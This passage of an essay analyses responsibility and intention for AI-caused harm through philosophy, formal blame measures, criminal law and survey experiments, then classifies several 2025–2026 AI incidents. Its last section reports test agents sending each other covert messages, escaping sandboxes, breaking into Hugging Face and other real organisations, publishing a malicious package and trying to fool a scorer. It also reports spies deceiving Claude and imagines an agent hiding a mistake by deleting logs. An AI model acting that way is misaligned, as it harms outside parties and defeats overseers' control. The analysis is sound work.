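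Kiener gives the most developed of these replies in *AI and Responsibility*, where he argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. By responsibility he means answerability, and a person is answerable if others can properly ask him to justify what he did. In Kiener's view, a person is answerable for a harm if he caused or helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if he did nothing wrong. His model case is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Most people would be appalled if the driver shrugged and said that it had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation, though a short one may be enough. Kiener thinks the engineers, testers and users of a self-driving car also owe an explanation when it crashes, however small their contributions were.

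Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive, and that most philosophers don't recognise this kind of answerability as genuine moral responsibility. Matthias used "responsible" for both owing an explanation and deserving reactions such as resentment. Kiener makes a good case that somebody nearly always owes an explanation. But if everyone took proper care, the patient may still have nobody they can fairly resent.

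### A score for each party

If everybody contributed, it would help to know how much each contribution mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a formula for this. A party's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the party's act became decisive, so that changing this act would change the outcome. If the act was not a cause at all, the score is 0. Their example is an election with 11 voters. If Mr B wins by 6 votes to 5, any of his six voters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If he wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

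In the first version of the hospital case, the chatbot's only fault is that it ignores allergies, and either the developer's test or the hospital's review would have caught it. Each party could have prevented the harm alone, so k is 0 for both and each scores 1.

Now suppose there are two faults. The chatbot ignores allergies, which only the developer's test would have revealed, and the hospital has loaded the wrong dosage table, which only the hospital's review would have revealed. The patient takes ten times the normal dose of a drug she is allergic to, and either mistake alone would have put her in intensive care. The developer's test would have made a difference only if the hospital had also done its review, so k is 1 and the developer scores 1/2. The hospital also scores 1/2, by the same reasoning.

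| | One fault | Two faults |
|---|---|---|
| What would have prevented the harm | Either check alone | Only both checks together |
| Other changes needed (k) | 0 | 1 |
| Developer's score | 1 | 1/2 |
| Hospital's score | 1 | 1/2 |
| Total | 2 | 1 |

These scores are not shares of a whole, so they need not add up to 1. They do in the two-fault case, but only by coincidence, and the scores of the eleven voters add up to 11/6. Kiener makes the same point without the mathematics, borrowing from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman the idea that responsibility is not a pie in which each extra person leaves less for the others, so someone can be fully responsible without being solely responsible.

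The developer scores lower when the hospital is also at fault because the formula measures how much difference an act made. The developer's omission is the same in both cases and was enough to injure the patient, but given the hospital's mistake, running the test would have made no difference. Kiener notes that philosophers who think of causing as transferring energy would reverse the ranking, since each act is sufficient by itself when there are two faults. The ranking therefore depends on which theory of causation is used, and a coder can't be expected to settle that.

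The score can also depend on luck. If doctors found that the overdose had harmed the patient before the allergy could, the developer's omission would no longer be a cause, and its score would fall to 0. Chockler and Halpern reach the same result for two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it first, so Billy scores 0, although his rock would have broken it a moment later. Kiener agrees that there is no answerability for an outcome when another cause brings it about first. That may be right for the injury, but a regulator trying to prevent the next one should care just as much about the skipped test, whether or not it caused this one.

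### What the developer believed

The degree of responsibility doesn't account for what each party knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame. It is the average of a party's degrees of responsibility across all the situations it thought possible before it acted, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

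Suppose the developer took it for granted that an untested chatbot would have the faults described above, but thought there was a 90% chance that the hospital would do its review. In the one-fault case, the review would have caught the problem, so the developer expected to cause harm only in the remaining 10% of situations, where it would score 1:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

In the two-fault case, the hospital's review could not have caught the allergy fault. The developer would score 1 if the hospital did its review, since its own omission would then be decisive, and 1/2 if the hospital did not:

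0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95

This reverses the order of the responsibility scores and seems closer to how most people would judge the developer. In the one-fault case the developer relied on a second check that could have worked, while in the two-fault case it left a danger that nobody else could have caught.

A company could abuse this measure by assuming that its customers check everything. Chockler and Halpern allow for this, because one can also calculate blame from what a party should have believed. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing its side effects. His blame is zero based on his actual beliefs, but quite high based on what he would have believed if he had read the literature and measured the patient's blood pressure. Similarly, if the developer's records showed that 80% of hospitals skip the review, the developer's degree of blame in the one-fault case would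 be 0.8 instead of 0.1.

### Choosing one main actor

The developer and the hospital have the same score in both cases, so a coder can't use the score to choose between them, or even to rule out the others. The chatbot scores 1 in both cases because there would have been no harm if it had given no answer, and the patient scores 1 because there would have been no harm if she hadn't taken the tablet. In the case with two faults, her score is twice that of either organisation that skipped a check, though nobody would call her the main party to blame. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, though they accept that moral judgments require both.

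*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among players according to what each one adds to every possible group. It handles some cases better than Chockler and Halpern's measure. Suppose a cloud company could have prevented a harm together with either the developer or the hospital. All three score 1/2 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, although only the cloud company's help was indispensable. The Shapley value gives the cloud company 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each, and these shares add up to 1. But the developer and the hospital are in symmetrical positions in the original two cases, so each still gets 1/2 in both.

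A coder needs a further rule to name one main actor, and the obvious options all have drawbacks. Choosing the nearest cause is simple, but it usually means choosing the AI system. Another option is to choose whoever departed from normal practice. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses a refined definition of cause that takes normality into account, since people's judgments about causes are known to depend on it. If most developers test and most hospitals don't review, this rule would single out the developer, but it would also excuse the hospital for following a bad custom.

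Gong (2025) proposes that when nobody seems to be responsible, primary responsibility should go to people who voluntarily did something that put the situation beyond control and who expected to benefit from it. This rule excludes the patient and the chatbot, and it fits a developer that released an unpredictable product for profit. It could also fit the hospital, if the hospital bought the chatbot to save money on staff. Gong claims only that every case contains at least one such person, so both the developer and the hospital may be primarily responsible under the rule.

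### Recording the roles separately

A classification doesn't have to name one main actor. For each incident, the AI Incident Database has separate fields for the alleged developer of the system, the alleged deployer (the organisation that put it to use) and the parties it allegedly harmed. An editor could enter the chatbot company, the hospital and the patient without deciding which mattered most. If one company both built and ran a system, its name would go in two fields. This makes the fields more useful than the Human label for finding developers. But they don't show whether the developer did anything wrong, and the word "alleged" is a reminder that the information usually comes from news reports.

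The EU's 2024 AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, once they apply, a provider must manage the risks, test the system, keep technical documents and correct faults found after the sale. A deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works.

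If the hospital's chatbot counted as high-risk, a regulator could separately ask whether the developer had tested it properly and whether the hospital had supervised it properly. Neither could use the other's breach to excuse its own. The regulator could also act on the skipped test in the case where the overdose took effect first, because the duty to test doesn't depend on whose mistake harmed the patient.

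Legal roles don't always match everyday ones. A company that sells software under its own name can be the provider even if someone else wrote all of it, and a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become a provider itself. The patient has no duties under the Act because she uses the chatbot privately. The provider is normally a company, so Thompson's problem recurs within it. The Act helps a regulator find the right organisation, but not the manager who cancelled the test.

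### Does naming the AI hide the people?

One objection to the MIT taxonomy's AI level is that it takes attention away from the people who built and chose the system. A chatbot can't pay compensation or change how a company tests its products. According to the 2025 chapter, it can't be morally responsible either, because blame makes sense only if its target can be affected by it, physically or mentally, and current AI systems can't be. The chapter leaves open whether future systems could be. It may therefore be correct to classify AI as the cause of a harm, but current AI systems can't be accountable for it.

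The best reply is that the label helps engineers prevent harm. Somebody has to fix the chatbot's handling of allergies, and they won't learn how from blaming the hospital or fining the developer. Chockler and Halpern suggest using their measure this way, to find a system's critical parts. A part that scores 1 for a good outcome is critical because its failure alone would prevent that outcome. If each of three parts scores 1/3, the system still works after any two of them fail, so engineers want low scores. If the developer and the hospital had both done their checks in the one-fault case, each check would score only 1/2 for keeping the patient safe, because either one would have been enough.

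This reply justifies recording the AI's part in a harm, but not leaving out the people's. The AI Incident Database also hosts the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which has a field for the known technical failure. An investigator can enter the allergy fault there and still name the developer and the hospital in their own fields. The MIT coder can choose only one Entity label: "AI" leaves out the developer, "Human" leaves out the chatbot, and "Other" doesn't show which people were involved.

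## When does harm caused by a developer count as intended?

Even when it's clear that a developer caused a harm, people can disagree about whether the developer intended it. The difficult case is an indifferent company that expected its model to injure patients but did not want it to. Whether the company intended the injuries depends on whether "intend" means expecting a result or wanting it, and the two AI taxonomies, American criminal law and a formal definition from computer science disagree about this.

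### Expecting harm and wanting it

Slattery and colleagues define an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. This covers a company that expects harm and is indifferent to it, but can leave out harm that somebody plainly wanted. Suppose a company builds a model to help it poison a city's water, thinks the plan has a one-in-ten chance of working, and succeeds. The poisoning was the purpose of the project, but the company did not expect it in the ordinary sense of thinking it likely. A coder who applied the definition literally would have to classify the poisoning as unintentional. Presumably no coder would do that, which suggests coders rely partly on their own idea of intention.

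*TASRA* distinguishes expecting harm from wanting it, and describes the harm caused by an indifferent company as "a side effect of a primary goal" such as profit. However, Critch and Russell don't define "intend", and a side effect is sometimes hard to tell from a means to the goal.

### Four levels of fault in criminal law

Lawyers have had to be more precise, because a sentence can depend on the answer. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for US states, has four levels of fault. For a harmful result, they are roughly:

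- *Purposely*: the person's conscious object is to cause the harm.
- *Knowingly*: the person is aware that the harm is practically certain.
- *Recklessly*: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the harm.
- *Negligently*: the person fails to notice such a risk, but should have noticed it.

Recklessness and negligence also require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. So a small lapse could be misconduct, in the sense of falling below a standard of care, without being negligence under the Code.

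Only the top level counts as intention, since the Code defines "intentionally" as "purposely". The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* gives an example of harm that someone causes knowingly but does not want. A children's rights campaigner blows up a factory that uses child labour, practically certain that the night guard will die, although she would prefer not to hurt him.

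The indifferent company thought that harm was likely, which may be less than practically certain. In that case it was reckless. But the number of users makes a large difference here. Suppose a company knows that its model will injure one user in 100,000. Any particular user is very unlikely to get hurt. With a million users, though, the company should expect about ten injuries, and the chance that nobody gets hurt is

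(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.00005

or about 1 in 22,000. The company can be practically certain that it will injure somebody, though it has no idea whom.

On this reading, nearly every large maker of cars or medicines knowingly injures people, and so does an AI company that tested its model properly and released it with a warning. A company is reckless only if the risk it took was unjustifiable, but the definition of "knowingly" has no such requirement, so a responsible company would need a separate legal justification, such as the benefits of its product.

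The careless company is in a different position. If a criminal statute doesn't mention a level of fault, the Code requires at least recklessness, so carelessness is normally a crime only where the statute expressly covers negligence. (The victims could still sue the company, since civil courts generally don't require a gross deviation.)

### Intention as a reason for acting

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, say roughly that a person intends an outcome if he would not have acted had his action made no difference to that outcome. If the patients were going to suffer the same injuries whatever the company did, the malicious company would have no reason to release its model, but the indifferent company would still release it for the money.

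The definition assumes that each company chooses the option with the highest expected value to itself. The table gives invented values for three companies, each of which pays 1 to release its model. The first cares only about money, the second only about hurting people, and the third equally about both.

| | Indifferent | Malicious | Mixed motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the money | 10 | 0 | 5 |
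| Value of the injuries | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Release the model | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Hold it back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold it back, but the injuries happen anyway | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Hold it back, but the money arrives anyway | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Hold it back, but both happen anyway | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the indifferent company were guaranteed the money whether or not it released the model, it would do better by holding the model back (10 instead of 9), so it intended to make money. Guaranteeing the injuries would not change its decision, so it did not intend them. The malicious company would hold the model back if the injuries were guaranteed, but would still release it if only the money were, so it intended the injuries and not the money.

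The rough version of the definition fails for the company with mixed motives. Guaranteeing either outcome alone is worth only 5, so the company would still release the model, and the rough version implies that it intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar example, in which Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch because he wants both of them dead. Either death would be reason enough, so he would go ahead even if one of them were about to die anyway. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove the reason to act, and counts everything in that set as something the person meant to affect. For Louis the set is both deaths, and for the company it is both the money and the injuries. This matters in practice because a company that wants to hurt people will usually want to make money as well.

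The results depend on how one describes the situation. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. By the definition, whoever diverts the trolley intends it to hit the man, because hitting him stops it. That person also intends the man's death if the model treats being hit and dying as one event, but not if it treats them as separate events.

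This complicates the *TASRA* story of X-corp, the company whose software gained users by getting existing ones to cause problems for each other. If the managers knew this, the problems were their means of growing the company. X-corp would have gained the users without running the software if the same problems were going to happen anyway, so by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition it intended the problems, though perhaps not the misery that followed. *TASRA* treats the harm as a side effect. The difference matters to a regulator because a company that doesn't profit from the harm itself might accept a cheap fix, while fixing the problems would remove X-corp's source of growth.

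What someone intended also depends on which alternative the action is compared with. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, save only George and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. He saves George. Compared with doing nothing, he intended only to save George, but compared with the more moral option of saving two people, he also intended to protect his shoes. Similarly, a company that releases a model without a safety test intended to earn money, compared with not releasing it, and to save the cost of the test, compared with testing it first. So the company can have skipped the test intentionally without intending any injuries.

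### The four companies under the four tests

The table shows how each test applies to the companies. The last row covers the company that tested its model and released it with a warning.

| Company | Slattery and colleagues, read literally | *TASRA* | *Model Penal Code* | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Careful | Unintentional | Harm not expected | No fault | Not intended |
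| (b) Careless | Unintentional | Harm not expected | Negligent, if the lapse was gross | Not intended |
| (c) Aware and indifferent | Intentional | Harm expected but not intended | Reckless, or knowing if harm was practically certain | Not intended |
| (d) Malicious | Intentional | Harm intended | Purposeful | Intended |
| Tested and warned | Intentional | Harm expected but not intended | No fault, or knowing if harm was practically certain | Not intended |

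The MIT definition counts harm by both the malicious company and the indifferent one as intended. The other three tests count only the malicious company's harm as intended, though *TASRA* and the Code also distinguish the indifferent company from the careless one.

Misconduct starts with carelessness, but neither AI taxonomy separates a careless company from a careful one. Only the Code does, and it uses negligence, which is not a form of intention. A better definition of "intentional" would not help, because both companies wanted the same thing and neither expected the harm, so they differ only in what they did to find out whether harm was likely.

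Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal with this through a separate measure, the degree of blameworthiness. To calculate it, one compares the action with an alternative:

blameworthiness = increase in the probability of harm × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The assessor chooses N, and a larger N means that cost reduces the score less. The final score is the highest score across all the alternatives. Suppose that N is 100, the test would have cost 10, and skipping it raised the chance of serious harm from 1% to 21%. The careless company, which skipped the test, scores at least 0.20 × (100 − 10)/100 = 0.18. The careful company, which ran it, can't score more than 0.01, because even withdrawing the product would have removed only the remaining 1% risk. As with Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, the assessor can use the probabilities that a company should have believed.

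This measure separates the careful company from the careless one, but it leaves out intention. An indifferent company and a malicious company that raised the risk equally, with the same alternatives and costs, get the same score. The measure also gives some support to the excuse that somebody else would have released the model anyway. If a rival would certainly have caused the same harm, the company's release did not make that harm more likely, so the company's blameworthiness is zero even if it wanted people to get hurt. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result but point out, in a similar example about a rigged election, that such certainty is unreasonable. The excuse is weaker when the rival's release was less certain.

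### The chairman who did not care

Most people seem to use "intentionally" more broadly than the Code does. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) randomly gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other story is almost the same, but the programme helps the environment.

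Most of the people who read about the harm (82%) said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally, although he knew just as much and cared just as little in both stories. Knobe got a similar result from 42 people with a story about a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill and doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. When the lieutenant's order moved the soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally, but when it moved them out of danger, 30% said he did so intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame but only 1.4 for praise.

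The chairman experiment has replicated very well in large samples. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated it with 7,982 people, who rated how intentional the harm or help was on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.34 for harm and 2.17 for help, a somewhat larger effect than in the original study. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, used a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany, of whom 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the help intentional. The gap was about 11 percentage points wider among people in managerial jobs, but this subgroup analysis was exploratory and needs confirmation.

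Researchers disagree about the explanation. Knobe thinks people's moral judgment of an outcome affects whether they call it intentional. Others think people read further attitudes into the chairman's remarks, or mistakenly call the harm intentional because they want to blame him. The German data show that people can assign blame without seeing intention. The 110 people who said the harm was not intentional still gave the chairman an average of 3.7 for blame on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 5.3 among those who said it was.

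These results support the MIT definition as a description of ordinary speech, at least for the indifferent company. They don't show that it is the right definition, and Knobe warned that ordinary language is not the final authority. The chairman's case is also unusually clear, since he was told that the harm *would* happen and said he didn't care. The company that tested its model and published a warning did care. The MIT definition still classifies the harm it caused as intended, but these experiments don't show whether most people would.

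### What does a company know?

Knobe's chairman makes the decision himself, so it is easy to tell what the company knew and intended. In a real company, an engineer may know that the model ignores allergies, and a salesperson may know that hospitals won't check the model's answers. Perhaps nobody knows both facts, so nobody realises patients are in danger.

The *Model Penal Code* defines a person to include corporations, where relevant. Under the Code, a corporation is guilty of many offences only if its board or a senior manager authorised, carried out or recklessly tolerated the crime. This test works if the directors of a malicious company planned the harm together, but it is less useful when the knowledge is spread among junior staff.

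One answer is to add up what the employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by using several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the required reports. The judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, and a federal appeals court upheld that instruction. By this rule, the AI company knew about both the allergies and the unchecked answers. The argument for the rule is that companies divide up information for their own convenience and should not escape the law by doing so. The argument against it is that it can attribute to a company a conclusion that nobody drew. American courts have been more reluctant to combine several employees' thoughts into an intention, which makes sense because two harmless aims don't amount to a plan to hurt someone.

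Managers might also avoid finding out about a fault. Under the Code, a person who is aware that something is very probably true counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes it isn't true. A manager who strongly suspects a fault and cancels a test to avoid confirming it may therefore count as knowing about the fault, rather than as merely careless.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit go further in *Group Agency* (2011), arguing that a group can hold beliefs that most of its members don't share. Suppose that three directors vote on whether their chatbot is dangerous:

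| Director | Will it sometimes recommend a wrong dose? | Would patients follow that advice? | So will patients get hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion. To act rationally, the board has to overrule one of these majorities. If it keeps the premises, its official view is that patients will get hurt, although two of the three directors disagree. List and Pettit think a group like this is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand the evidence and has control over what it does. An AI company with a safety team and the power to delay a release seems to meet these conditions. A sceptic could reply that the board's "belief" is only the result of a voting rule, and that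 blaming the company excuses the directors. List and Pettit answer the second objection by holding that individuals can be responsible as well as the group.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach a similar position with an example about overfishing. If every fisherman expects the others to overfish, each has a low degree of blameworthiness, because he probably could not save the stock by stopping alone. The group, treated as a single agent, has a degree of blameworthiness close to 1, because the fishermen could have saved the stock together. Similarly, each employee might correctly say that the release would have gone ahead without him, although the company could have stopped it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

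Ordinary people also seem willing to treat groups as agents. In *The Group Knobe Effect*, Michael and Szigeti used experiments based on Knobe's to study whether people ascribe intentions, blame and praise to groups. They concluded that people intuitively attribute agency and responsibility to groups.

### Can an AI system intend harm?

Some risks in the MIT repository are labeled both AI and Intentional. By the literal definition, this means that an AI system was pursuing a goal and expected the outcome. The system need not have been conscious or wicked.

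Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner wrote their definitions partly with autonomous AI in mind. Their definition of intention applies to any agent that assigns probabilities to what its actions might cause and values to the possible outcomes, including a program that plans by comparing expected scores.

Researchers could also apply the definition in an experiment. Suppose an AI agent makes a mistake in a company's accounts and then deletes the log that recorded it. Researchers could run the agent again in a copy of the system where it can tell that nobody will read the log. If the agent leaves the log alone this time, it probably deleted the original to hide the mistake. If it deletes the log anyway, perhaps to save disk space, the concealment was a side effect. Researchers can repeat this test hundreds of times while changing only one fact, which they could not do with a board of directors.

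The definition is harder to apply to language models because they have no explicit list of values. Researchers have to infer a model's preferences from its behavior, which may change with the wording of the request. If a model's choices are too inconsistent, it may have no stable preferences for the definition to describe.

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, argues that a bare language model only predicts which words are likely to come next. It doesn't literally believe anything, because it can't check its words against the world. If he is right, such a model can't expect an outcome either, so it can't intend one. He accepts words like "knows" as convenient shorthand, and allows that they become more appropriate when a model is part of a larger system that can observe and act. His argument is therefore weaker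 for today's agents, which run programs, look at the results and change their plans. It is still a good reason not to attribute intent to a chatbot that merely gives a patient the wrong dose.

This debate does not arise in criminal law for now. The Code's definition of a person mentions human beings, corporations and unincorporated associations but not software, so a prosecutor would have to look for fault in the people or company behind the system. The system's behaviour may not show whether they were at fault. An agent can delete logs to hide its mistakes even if the company that released it was careful, and a malicious company can do harm with a simple program that has no goals.

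## How do the classifications handle the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026?

In three of the four incidents below, AI agents, which can run programs and act on the results, broke into other people's computers while their developer was testing them. In the other, spies used a commercial model. Most of the facts come from the developers, who have an interest in protecting their reputations. The main outside evidence consists of an investigation of one incident by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and almost 100 pages of government correspondence about another.

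### Spies with a commercial model

Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, detected suspicious activity in mid-September and disclosed the espionage campaign on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary of the findings by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group tried to break into about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group tricked Claude into treating the work as defensive security testing, and Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

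Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared what it had learned with government agencies, as The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reported.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI explained that it had been testing in July how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the agents in environments that were supposed to be sealed and switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release caused most of the trouble, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was also involved.

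Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since no model has solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for each other in an internal software service, and some exploited a weakness in that service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its live systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

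OpenAI had warnings from around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to the same kind of test that later produced the attack, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over the software service itself. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found a new way to leave messages.

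Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might have been responsible. It told Hugging Face that day and the public a day later.

### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into real organisations, three in total. The models' task was to find secret information hidden on another machine, and their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

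The three models behaved differently:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It did this in four runs. In all four it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it never stopped for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose login details the model then used to get further in. Early on, the model had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then talked itself into believing that everything was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.
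- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, had found all three incidents by the next day, and notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

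### A question about medicine spending

OpenAI's other incident began during an internal test, when it asked an agent to find information online about public spending on medicines, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a detailed timeline, based on documents that an Australian minister tabled in parliament that November.

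Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then got past the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach two weeks later.

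### The labels

The table applies the published definitions to these facts. The fixed categories are from Google DeepMind's list. In the 2026 list by Bengio and colleagues, the espionage would still be misuse and the other three cases would be malfunctions.

| Case | Fixed category | Entity | Intent | Timing | *TASRA* type | Fact that could change a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | Misuse | Human | Intentional | Post-deployment | State weaponization | Whether the group worked for a state |
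| Attack on Hugging Face | Misalignment | AI | Intentional | Pre-deployment | Bigger than expected | What OpenAI's staff understood from the warnings |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Misalignment (Opus 4.7, perhaps Mythos 5) or mistake (research model) | Other | Intentional (Opus 4.7) or Unintentional (the other two) | Pre-deployment | Bigger than expected | Whether the set-up or the models were mainly at fault |
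| Medicare portal | Misalignment | AI | Intentional | Pre-deployment | Bigger than expected | Whether the agent could tell that it was breaking in |

Several of these labels are debatable, including Human as the Entity in the espionage case. I chose Human because the group started the campaign and lied to Claude to get its help. Anthropic also presents the campaign as misuse by malicious people, and MIT's coders classify a risk as its source presents it. Someone could still choose AI because Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. If the group turned out to be ordinary criminals, the MIT labels would stay the same, but the *TASRA* type would change to criminal weaponization.

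Entity can also be Other when people and an AI system cause a harm together. A broad reading of that rule would put all four cases under Other, because people started every one of these agents, and the label would no longer help to tell the cases apart. The table uses it only for Anthropic's tests, where the developer itself divides the blame between the set-up and the model. Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software and set-up around the model), but it also wrote that Mythos 5's efforts to publish the package fell short of ideal behaviour. A coder who took the set-up as the main cause would choose Human and Unintentional, since nobody at either company expected a break-in.

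Anthropic's account is convenient for the company, because a misconfigured test is easier to fix than a badly trained model. It seems roughly accurate for the research model, which stopped, but less accurate for Opus 4.7. Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR when it published the account. A reviewer with access to all the transcripts might divide the blame differently.

In both Anthropic cases, somebody told Claude something untrue that made an attack look legitimate, which the labels don't show. The spies lied about who they were, and Anthropic's own instructions were wrong about the internet. The cases differ almost entirely in what the people meant to do, which is a good reason to record human intent even when a model carries out the attack.

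#### Mistake or misalignment?

Google DeepMind counts a harm as misalignment only if the model caused it knowingly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents' actions "were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This is supported by METR's finding that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway. Of the 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the message board before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part.

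Opus 4.7 also fits the definition, because it continued after recognising that its target was real. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which partly excuses it. The definition doesn't require a model to be pursuing a goal of its own, and Anthropic saw no evidence that any of its models was doing so.

Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It had concluded that it was in a simulation, so in the everyday sense it did not know that it was harming anyone. But Google DeepMind uses "knowingly" more broadly, and Mythos 5 had written a prediction of the harm in its reasoning. Its efforts don't look much like a mistake either, because Google DeepMind's list limits mistakes to a short run of outputs. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with the package service. It tried to find a phone number so it could get an email address, then tried to get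 money to pay for a phone number, and finally found an email provider that didn't ask for one.

Whether the Medicare agent's case counts as misalignment or a mistake depends on the agent's reasoning. OpenAI's email to Services Australia, as quoted by Information Age, describes what the agent did to the server but not what it thought it was doing. Misalignment seems more likely, because the agent had already failed to get unpublished data elsewhere and leaving a test file looks like deliberate probing. If the agent turned out to have believed that its way in was a normal feature of the portal, the case would count as a mistake and its Intent label would change to Unintentional.

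#### Whose intention?

OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face attack was unintended, but the table labels it Intentional. Both are correct. OpenAI meant that nobody at the company wanted the attack, while the MIT label depends on what the entity expected. The entity here is the AI agents, which were trying to get into Hugging Face and expected to succeed. If a coder decided that OpenAI's decisions were the main cause, Entity would change to Human and Intent to Unintentional. The two labels are supposed to answer separate questions, but here the choice of Entity determines Intent.

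OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents broke in. OpenAI's report describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many already believed that their tasks had no solution, and had worked out how to produce the secret codes that were supposed to prove success. They held back from using the codes because they wrongly thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The difference matters to anyone designing such tests, but it doesn't change the label. In both accounts the break-in was a means to the agents' end, so it was intended even on a narrower test of intention that asks for the agent's reason for acting.

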